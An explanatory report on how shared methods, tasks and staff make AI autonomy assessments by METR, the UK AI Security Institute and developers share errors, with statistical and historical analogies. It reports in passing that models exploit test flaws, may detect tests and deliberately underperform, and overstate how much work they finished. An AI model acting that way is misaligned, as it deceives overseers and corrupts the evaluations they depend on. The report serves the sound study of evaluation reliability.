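# Shared methods and staff as a source of common error in assessments of AI autonomy

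## Who assesses AI autonomy, and why their agreement matters

An autonomy assessment is a published judgement of how much an AI system can do without human help and whether that ability is dangerous. AI companies publish assessments of their own models, and government institutes and a few organisations independent of both also publish assessments. Companies rely on them when deciding whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it. Politicians and campaigners cite them when arguing over whether AI development is moving too fast.

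Most of the assessments concern one of two dangers. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues something its developers never intended and people cannot stop or correct it. Assessors cannot safely stage such an event, so they test for abilities that a system would need beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, describes simplified self-replication exercises, in which a system has to copy itself onto other computers. Success rates on these exercises rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the institute had no evidence of a model trying to copy itself of its own accord.

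The other danger is AI research acceleration, the factor by which AI systems speed up the development of new ones. If that factor grows large, each generation of models arrives sooner and helps build the next, and people have less time to notice and respond to problems. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied this inside the AI company Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarised the results in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained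 most of the increase.

### The assessors

Developers know their own models best. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can test a model before anyone outside the company sees it, and can question the employees who work with it every day. They also stand to lose money if the results are unwelcome. Each has a safety policy built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy requires stronger precautions, such as tighter security around the model.

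The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which these companies belong, describes the usual procedure. The company tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, checks how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go on with training or release. The policy does not require these steps for a model that has not crossed the threshold, so much depends on the initial test. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated policies of this kind in 2025. Most such arrangements are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of the practices legal requirements.

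Government institutes do their own testing and report to officials as well as to the public. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by the time of its trends report. Its autonomy tests cover self-replication and simplified versions of AI research. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

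The remaining assessors are independent evaluators, where "independent" means only that they are outside both government and the AI companies. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has mostly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would catch them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research, which began in London, is best known for testing whether models deceive the people who oversee them.

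METR has more influence than its size would suggest. Its chart of how fast AI systems are improving is widely cited in public debate about AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study from Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". They credit the chart with helping to persuade people, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders, to support a slowdown, and they presume that it has swayed investors too. An error in the chart would therefore affect many people outside the companies whose models appear on it.

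### How they measure autonomy

Assessors usually score models on a task suite, which is a fixed set of tasks. In the suite behind METR's chart, one task might be to build a working classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort new items into categories. Whoever attempts the task gets written instructions and a place to submit the result, and an automatic scorer marks the submission as a success or failure.

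METR measures how hard a task is by paying skilled professionals to do it and timing them. The time they need is the task's human baseline. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that METR averages the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

An AI model then attempts the same task inside a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and lets it work in steps. For example, the model can write code, run it, read the error message and try again. METR normally makes six separate runs per task, because the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next.

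METR uses the model's successes and failures, along with the human times, to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes, roughly as long as it takes to look up a fact online. GPT-5, from 2025, has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

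These figures describe the difficulty of the work, though people often misread them as the time an AI system can work unattended. A model is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. A 50% success rate is an average over tasks of a given length, and the model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model solved about a third of them on every run, another third on none, and the rest on some runs.

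The doubling time is how long it takes for the best models' time horizon to double. METR's original estimate, for models released between 2019 and early 2025, was about seven months.

METR (2026) has drawn its tasks from three collections:

- HCAST consists of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses a selection of them.
- RE-Bench is a small set of open-ended problems in machine learning research, each of them a day's work for an expert.
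- SWAA, short for Software Atomic Actions, consists of very short software tasks, which METR wrote so that it could measure models from before 2023.

The best models are becoming too capable for these tasks to measure. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it was then using. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results that November. The new version has much longer tasks and some that require judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

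### Agreement, and two kinds of independence

Assessors have often reached the same conclusion about the same model. How reassuring this is depends on how each assessor reached it, which readers can't tell from the conclusions alone. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen no other evidence. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a field of research.

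When people ask whether an assessor is independent, they usually mean independent of the company whose model it assesses. They want to know who pays the assessor, who grants access to the model, and who can cut passages from the report. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material from METR's study of research acceleration, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Such arrangements affect whether an assessor can see what it needs and report what it found.

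They have little bearing on whether two assessors are independent of each other, which is the subject of this report. Two assessors are independent in this sense if a mistake by one gives no reason to expect the same mistake from the other. Two assessors with no ties to the company can still lack this independence if they used the same tasks or formula, or trained in the same place and learned to make the same assumptions.

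The UK AI Security Institute's work on cybersecurity is a mild example. The institute, a government body, estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete unaided was doubling about every eight months, or possibly faster. METR, a nonprofit, had originally estimated seven months for a suite made up largely of other software work, and the institute described doubling times across domains as similar. But the institute took its method from METR, which it also helps fund, so a flaw in the idea of the time horizon would have affected both results. Badly built tasks in METR's suite could not have affected the institute's result, because it used its own tasks and its own expert estimates of how long each would take. Their agreement is therefore stronger evidence than either finding alone, but weaker than agreement between two independent findings.

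The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two kinds of outside assessment. An assessor may confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests or checking its reasoning, or may examine the same claim by different methods, which the Forum calls a robustness assessment. Both kinds compare the assessor's work with the developer's. Three outside assessors could each depart from the developer's methods and still repeat one another's mistakes if they all chose the same alternative.

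### What would settle the question

Evidence can help show how much the assessors' agreement is worth once that question is split into smaller ones. The first is which faults could mislead several assessors at once.

Assessors could share several sources of error. METR's tasks have clear criteria for success so that a program can mark them, and METR has found that models do substantially worse when the marking covers the overall quality of the work. Any assessor who relies on automatic marking may therefore overrate models for practical work. The human baselines could also be wrong. METR thinks its own baseline times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background for each task that someone in the job would have. Assumptions can spread between assessors just as tasks do. METR objected that Anthropic's February argument overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly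 speed up research before it could take the work over entirely. An assessor who had overlooked the same possibility would have had no reason to object.

Some errors come from the models being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves differently whenever it detects a test, it could mislead every assessor who tests it. New tasks would not help much unless the model failed to recognise them as a test.

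At least one fault of this kind has occurred, on a modest scale. In early 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, as METR (2026) explained that March. Estimates for older models changed less. At a doubling time of seven months, 20% is a little over two months of progress. Anyone who had quoted the higher figures before the correction had repeated the mistake, however careful their own work was.

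The direction of an error matters as much as its size. If shared methods make models look more capable than they are, companies and governments may take unnecessary precautions. If the methods make models look less capable, a company can release a model without safeguards that its own policy would have required, and outside assessors who used the same methods will have agreed that the safeguards were unnecessary.

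It remains to be seen whether methods without a given fault produce the same answer. Such a method can be useful even if it is cruder than the time horizon, as long as it has different weaknesses. If its result matches the assessors' conclusion, the shared fault is less likely to explain their agreement. Otherwise, someone has to work out which result is wrong, and it may well be the newer one.

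## What agreement is worth when assessors can make the same mistake

Averaging several estimates usually gives a better answer than picking one of them, because estimates that are too high tend to cancel out estimates that are too low. Averaging does not remove an error that pushes every assessor's estimate in the same direction. The more closely the assessors' errors are correlated, the less averaging helps.

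### Estimates with errors in common

Suppose that n assessors each estimate the doubling time, and each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors are as likely to be high as low, and they all have the same variance, σ², which is the average of the squared error. Any two assessors' errors have a correlation of r, which is 0 if knowing one assessor's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if all the errors are identical.

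The variance of a sum is the variance of each term plus a covariance for each ordered pair of terms. Here there are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². The mean is the sum divided by n, so its variance is the sum's variance divided by n²:

variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

With k fully independent assessors, the variance of the mean would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of assessors, which is how many independent ones would be as informative as the dependent ones at hand:

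k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For six assessors with r = 0.6, k = 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5. A similar seventh assessor would raise it only to 1.52. As n grows, k approaches 1/r, so no number of such assessors is worth more than about 1.7 independent assessors. Averaging reduces the error specific to each assessor, but not the error they share, which has variance rσ².

| Assessors | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
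|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.54 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| 12 | 5.71 | 2.79 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| No limit | 10.00 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.11 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) called this result surprising and set out to explain the intuition behind it.

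The value of 0.6 is invented for illustration, but shared tasks could produce it. Suppose each of the six assessors scores a model on 100 tasks, 60 shared by all six and 40 used by no one else, and the only source of error is which tasks happen to be in the suite. The correlation between any two assessors' errors is then exactly 0.6. Together they have used 300 different tasks, yet their average is only as precise as if one assessor had used 150. Adding an assessor whose error was unrelated to the others' would raise the effective number of assessors from 1.5 to 2.5, if the combined result gave the new assessor the right weight. Adding another one like the first six would help much less.

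The r in the formula is the correlation between the assessors' errors, which can be quite different from the correlation between their results. Two accurate assessors will give similar figures for every model they test, even if their errors are unrelated, because both are close to the truth.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

Many assessments end in a verdict, for example that a model is below a capability threshold. The weight of that verdict is the probability of getting it if the model is below the threshold, divided by the probability of getting it if the model is above. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that the model is below the threshold by this ratio.

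The numbers in this example are invented. Each assessor says "below" with probability 0.9 if the model is below the threshold and 0.3 if it isn't. One such verdict multiplies the odds that the model is below the threshold by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so someone who started at even odds would then be 75% confident that it is.

If six independent assessors all say "below", their ratios multiply to 3⁶ = 729. Even odds then become 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%.

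Now suppose that all six use a method with a 20% chance of failing, and that when it fails they all say "below" whatever the truth. To keep the comparison fair, each assessor taken singly should be exactly as reliable as before. Let a be the probability that an assessor says "below" about a model that is below when the method works, and b the probability of saying it about a model that is above. Then:

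0.9 = 0.2 + 0.8a, so a = 0.875

0.3 = 0.2 + 0.8b, so b = 0.125

When the method works, the assessors err independently. The probability that all six say "below" is therefore:

if the model is below: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875⁶ = 0.2 + 0.359 = 0.559

if the model is above: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁶ = 0.2 + 0.000003 ≈ 0.200

The ratio is 0.559/0.200, or about 2.8, so six unanimous verdicts are now worth slightly less than a single verdict. The adjustment to a and b makes little difference. If the assessors kept their original rates of 0.9 and 0.3 whenever the method worked, the ratio would be about 3.1.

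The chance of failure also limits how far agreement can shift the odds. If the model is above the threshold, all the assessors will still say "below" at least 20% of the time, so their unanimity can multiply the odds by at most 1/0.2 = 5, however many of them there are. Even a 1% chance of failure reduces the multiplier for the six verdicts from 729 to about 50.

This argument applies only to faults that lead assessors to answer "below". If a fault would make every assessor answer "above", a unanimous "below" shows that it did not occur. Automatic marking tends to overrate models, so it is a poor reason to doubt that a model is below a threshold. The possibility that the model recognised the tests and deliberately did worse on them is a much better reason.

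The same problem limits a well-known argument for trusting majorities. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from the 18th century, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and the voters err independently. The assessors in the example above don't err independently, so when the model is above the threshold, the majority will be wrong at least 20% of the time, even with a thousand assessors.

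### Unanimity as a warning

In the example, two verdicts that agree multiply the odds by 3.8, which is more than one verdict does. Each further agreeing verdict weakens the case, and the multiplier falls to 3.7 with three verdicts, 2.8 with six and 1.8 with twelve.

This is because unanimity is also evidence about the method. Six independent assessors of this quality would quite often disagree, even about a model below the threshold, whereas a failed method makes them all agree. For someone who began at even odds, the six verdicts raise the probability that the method has failed from 20% to about 53%.

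Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect with examples from archaeology, criminal law and cryptography. In the archaeology example, a laboratory test that is wrong 30% of the time looks for a trace element that shows whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. One pot in a hundred came from a maker who added the element deliberately, and such pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence in a British origin peaks after five positive results in a row, then falls back towards 50% as it becomes increasingly likely that the pot is one of those with the added element.

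Gunn and colleagues use police line-ups as an example. In experiments, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and, they estimate, an innocent one about 13% of the time. They assume that in a badly run line-up, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If one line-up in a hundred is like this, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one in ten thousand is, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. Gunn and colleagues relate this to a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which the court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to condemn him.

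If a failed method still provides a little information, confidence falls at first and then rises again as results accumulate, though the rise may take far more assessors than the field of AI has.

A dissenting assessor does not always make a verdict more trustworthy. In the example with the 20% failure, five verdicts of "below" and one of "above" multiply the odds by 7⁴ = 2,401, but only because the example assumes that every assessor says "below" when the method fails, so any dissent shows that it worked. If each assessor still said "above" one time in ten when the method failed, unanimity and a five-to-one split would each multiply the odds by about 5.

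### Whether varied evidence counts for more

In philosophy of science, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the claim that varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that the thesis can fail, although the calculations above seem to support it.

In a simple version of their model, an instrument is either reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer, or it answers "yes" at random with some fixed probability, whatever the truth. Suppose that an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one says "yes" 20% of the time. Two "yes" answers can come from a single instrument or from two separate ones:

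one instrument, used twice: (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2²) / (0.8 × 0.2²) = 0.232/0.032 = 7.25

two instruments, used once each: [(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2)]² = 2.25² ≈ 5.06

Using the same instrument twice can give stronger evidence than using two different instruments. An unreliable instrument that says "yes" at random 20% of the time would say it twice in a row only 4% of the time, so a second "yes" is a reason to trust the instrument and therefore its first answer. The single instrument gives stronger evidence whenever 2(1 − a)(1 − ρ) is greater than 1, where ρ is the chance that an instrument is reliable and a is the probability that an unreliable one says "yes". This requires instruments that are probably unreliable but seldom say "yes" by chance.

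In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), François Claveau objected to the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random. An unreliable source may instead be biased and give the same answer every time, so asking it again adds nothing. With the same 20% figures, two "yes" answers from one instrument multiply the odds by 2.25, the same as one answer, while "yes" answers from two instruments still multiply them by 5.06. Claveau found that with biased sources the thesis holds when full independence is compared with full dependence, but can fail again between those extremes. In *Variety of Evidence* (2020), Jürgen Landes instead used entropy to measure variety and found that the thesis held in many of his models but not all.

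AI assessments involve both kinds of unreliability. A model's luck on a particular run and many mistakes in setting up a test are random, and an outside assessor can catch them by repeating the company's test. A task with a wrong answer key is biased, because it marks the same correct solution as a failure every time anyone submits it. Most faults that could mislead several assessors at once are biases, so Claveau's version fits them better and variety is worth having.

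### Programs that failed together

Software engineers have directly tested whether people who work separately make separate mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

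Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, write the same program. It had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

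Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student computed the angle between them but overlooked one of the two angles that mean a straight line, 180 degrees. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. Shared teaching probably doesn't explain the joint failures, because they involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others,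 so different people make mistakes in the same places.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. They called the programming process casual, the problem small and the testing inadequate. They also pointed to a UCLA study in which programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested whether failures were independent. A NASA study, which the reply identifies as *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities and a process close to the one the critics recommended,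 and one of the critics took part. The study also found that the failures were not independent.

Voting between the programs still helped. The average program in the original experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on 0.004%, a reduction of about 94%. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.0001%. Knight and Leveson never argued that the technique was useless, and they warned that their result came from versions of one small program and might not extend to others. Such experiments now take less work to run. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to try many versions again now that language models can write them.

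AI assessors are in a worse position than the students in one respect. The students had never seen each other's work, while assessors read one another's papers, borrow tasks and hire from the same places. The size of the effect does not carry over, since judging an AI system is a very different job from writing a few hundred lines of Pascal. But if people tend to make the same mistakes where a problem is hard, assessors probably do too, and are most likely to do so on steps such as inferring from a test score what a model could do in the world. Recruiting assessors from different backgrounds might not prevent this.

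### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists face something closer to the assessors' problem. They compare projections from dozens of computer models built at different institutes, and have often treated agreement between the models as a reason for confidence. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) objected in *What does it mean when climate models agree?* that this agreement means little unless we know how independent the models are, which the literature at the time did not address.

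Reto Knutti and colleagues, in *Climate model genealogy* (2013), found that most climate models were closely tied to their own predecessors and that some had exchanged ideas and code with others. They built a family tree by grouping models with similar patterns of temperature and rainfall. Models that shared components tended to end up close together in the tree, according to a review by Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (2019).

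In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) estimated how many independent models a set of 24 climate models was equivalent to. They mapped each model's errors by comparing its simulation of the late 20th century with observations of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloud cover and wind. All the models had errors resembling the average error map, so Pennell and Reichler removed that common pattern and measured in two ways how similar the remaining errors were. The first method gave about 9 independent models and the second about 7.5. With the common pattern left in, the second method gave only three or four.

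Most of the similarity was shared by all the models, whoever had built them. Pennell and Reichler identified nine pairs of models that came from the same centre or shared code, but leaving out six of the duplicates raised the effective number of models by less than 10%.

Their count differs from the one derived at the start of this section. Their second method uses the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, and when every pair of models has the same correlation r, it gives n / (1 + (n − 1)r²). Six assessors with r = 0.6 would count as 2.1 on this measure, instead of 1.5. It measures how many distinct patterns of error there are, not how precise the average is.

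Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, doubted that such counts had a sound basis. If there were eight independent models, each as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that all eight missed on the same side would be 1 in 128. The models' estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled ran from 2.1 to 4.4 °C, so by this reasoning one could be 99% sure that the true value lay in that range. Annan and Hargreaves thought this far too confident, given the limitations that all the models have in common. Their objection applies most strongly to the figures of 7.5 and 9, which leave out the error that every model shares, the error most likely to mislead anyone who relies on the models' agreement.

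Annan and Hargreaves also pointed out that climate models can be similar without having copied from each other, because developers build them all to reproduce the same climate and adjust them to match the same observations. They found a French and an American model with unusually similar temperature maps but no obvious connection, and argued against giving such pairs less weight. They preferred to ask whether knowing one model's output would help someone predict another's, given what the whole group looked like. It did for models from the same institute, where a simple rule based on one model's output gave the right answer for another an average probability of 9%, compared with 4% for a blind guess.

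Abramowitz and colleagues argue that all climate models should represent a process in the same way where observations settle how it works, and that independence is valuable where the evidence is weak and modellers have to choose. Likewise, nobody gains if AI assessors disagree about whether a program runs, but it would be useful if they made different choices about what a task suite should include, or how far success on it predicts success at real work. The finding about institutes also suggests that six organisations with separate staff and funding may still share most of their errors if they all approach the problem in the same way.

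### The limits of a track record

The programmers had a reference program and the climate scientists had decades of observations, so both could measure errors directly. AI assessors seldom learn for certain whether a verdict was right. The invented example from earlier shows why they might not be able to tell from their record of agreement how far they depend on one another.

In that example, the verdicts of two assessors have a correlation of only 0.03 when the model is below the threshold, but 0.58 when it is above. The shared failure makes every assessor say "below", which they would nearly always say about a model below the threshold anyway, so the failure is visible only when they all miss a model above it. A long record of verdicts on models below the threshold would therefore make the assessors look almost independent until the first time their dependence did harm.

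Engineers have faced the same obstacle with software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low. The alternative is to look for the causes of shared error directly, by tracing which tasks, formulas and assumptions each assessor's verdict depends on.

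## What published verdicts rest on

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Developers usually publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. In its *System Card* (2026) for the new model, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research, and added that METR's testing had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The weight that METR's verdict adds to Anthropic's depends on the evidence each used.

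### Two verdicts on one model

A model meets Anthropic's threshold if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has sped up dramatically, probably because of automation. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a lasting doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI.

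The most important evidence on the first condition was the experience of Anthropic's staff, who had used Mythos 5.1 in their daily work before its release. It did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a job it had finished, and ignored important instructions.

Anthropic also has a private test, CoBench. A model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another AI model marks the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less.

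To assess the second condition, Anthropic used internal measures of research speed, many of them confidential. It also used its own version of the capability index from the research group Epoch AI, an index that combines many test scores into one number.

METR (2026) relied mostly on information from Anthropic. The company gave METR the scores of Mythos 5.1 and other models on 212 benchmarks, filled in a questionnaire, and let METR interview an employee who follows AI's effect on the company's research. METR combined this with what it knew about earlier models and trends. METR also had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran three tests. Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, Sunlight requires open-ended research and a written report, and the third test covers reasoning about conceptual arguments.

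Mythos 5.1 did much better on the speedrun than Anthropic's earlier public models, but was below expert level on the other two tests, which need more judgement. METR concluded that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

The two verdicts therefore share much of their evidence. If Anthropic had made mistakes in running its benchmarks, or if its staff had misjudged the model, METR's verdict could have contained the same error. METR's own work adds the results of the two judgement tests. These results fit what the Anthropic employee told METR, and an error in Anthropic's benchmarks could not have produced them. But two tests are not many, and drawing the conclusion from them requires assuming that much AI research offers little feedback and so calls for judgement. METR described this view as tentative.

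METR also used a source that it could not disclose, which made it more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Readers can't tell whether that source was independent of Anthropic. METR was also not trying to check whether Anthropic had applied its threshold correctly, so the right phrase is "consistent with", which is weaker than "confirmed".

### How METR ran out of hard tasks

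METR used to rely much more on its own measurements. In late 2025 it judged that OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a low-risk improvement on earlier models. It cited the model's time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), which was in line with the trend.

By the following June this had become difficult. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not establish a limit. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported this.

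The same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the tests so often that its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR (2026) did not consider either figure reliable. It still concluded, from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible.

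METR's verdicts that autumn followed the same pattern. METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, again with ten business days of access. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on the speedrun, a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR thought this model was a substantial step up on tasks with checkable results but was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

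Anthropic had also run out of hard tasks. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of its automated research tests, so it did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

This changes which assessors are likely to make the same mistake. When METR relied on its task suite, a bad task could distort its verdicts on every company's models, but not the verdicts of a developer that used other tests. Now that METR relies more on what developers tell it, a mistake in Anthropic's data can affect both Anthropic's and METR's verdicts on the same Anthropic model, but not METR's verdicts on OpenAI's models. The newer arrangement is therefore worse for a reader who wants a second opinion on one particular model.

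The trend also cannot show whether a new model is far above it, the case in which the model is most dangerous. Only evidence about the model itself can show this, and METR's evidence of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol came largely from OpenAI.

### The UK institute's cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is further removed from METR than METR is from the developers, but it uses METR's method to measure the length of cyber tasks. Its December 2025 trends report gave the eight-month doubling time mentioned earlier, for the length of tasks that models complete half the time.

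In May 2026, AISI published a faster rate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Its new estimate, calculated in February, was that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, this time measured at an 80% success rate. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had since performed well above this trend. AISI noted that METR's software results implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

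The institute calculated that figure itself from METR's 80% time horizons, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview from late 2024. Including Mythos Preview, which it left out, would have lowered the figure to 4 months. Matching the period and the success rate was a sensible way to compare the two trends. But the choice of period matters a great deal, and two assessors can seem to disagree simply because they start counting in different years. For a 50% success rate, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

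As before, the institute used its own tasks and experts. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, for example by working out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The institute also set its own limits on how long a model could work.

Both assessors use time horizons and fit an exponential curve to the best models' results over time. The institute calls time horizons "inexact predictors of performance" because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and has little trouble with others that people find hard. If the time a task takes people is a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, the measure could mislead both assessors.

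The two assessors also test many of the same models. Only a few models set the trend, so if two unusually strong ones are released close together, the trend will look steeper on both task suites, even if neither assessor has made a measurement error. Anyone who treats the two doubling times as separate estimates of how fast AI improves in general will be counting the same releases twice.

Both also rely on estimated times, especially for long tasks. By May 2026 the institute had timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and used estimates for the rest. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Suppose the best time horizon appears to grow from 15 minutes to 4 hours in 18 months. That is four doublings, or one every 4.5 months. If experts tend to overestimate long tasks, and the 4-hour tasks really take 2 hours, there have been only three doublings,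 or one every 6 months. Different experts could easily make this same mistake on different tasks.

The institute acknowledged the limits of its results. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which took 12 hours, and few measurements of how long they take people. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and also the sixth once the institute removed its limit on tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. METR reached the limit of its own task suite with Mythos Preview. Its estimate for an early version was at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

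The institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task, which is low. In other tests it allows up to 100 million and finds that models would probably improve with even more. It kept the low limit because models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. Recent models gain the most from a larger allowance, so without the limit progress would presumably have looked faster than a doubling every 4.7 months. The 4.7 and 4.2 figures are therefore close partly because of a limit that the institute chose for practical reasons.

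The institute checked whether its result depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The result is therefore unlikely to be a fluke involving a single model, but this check does not test the measure or the estimated times.

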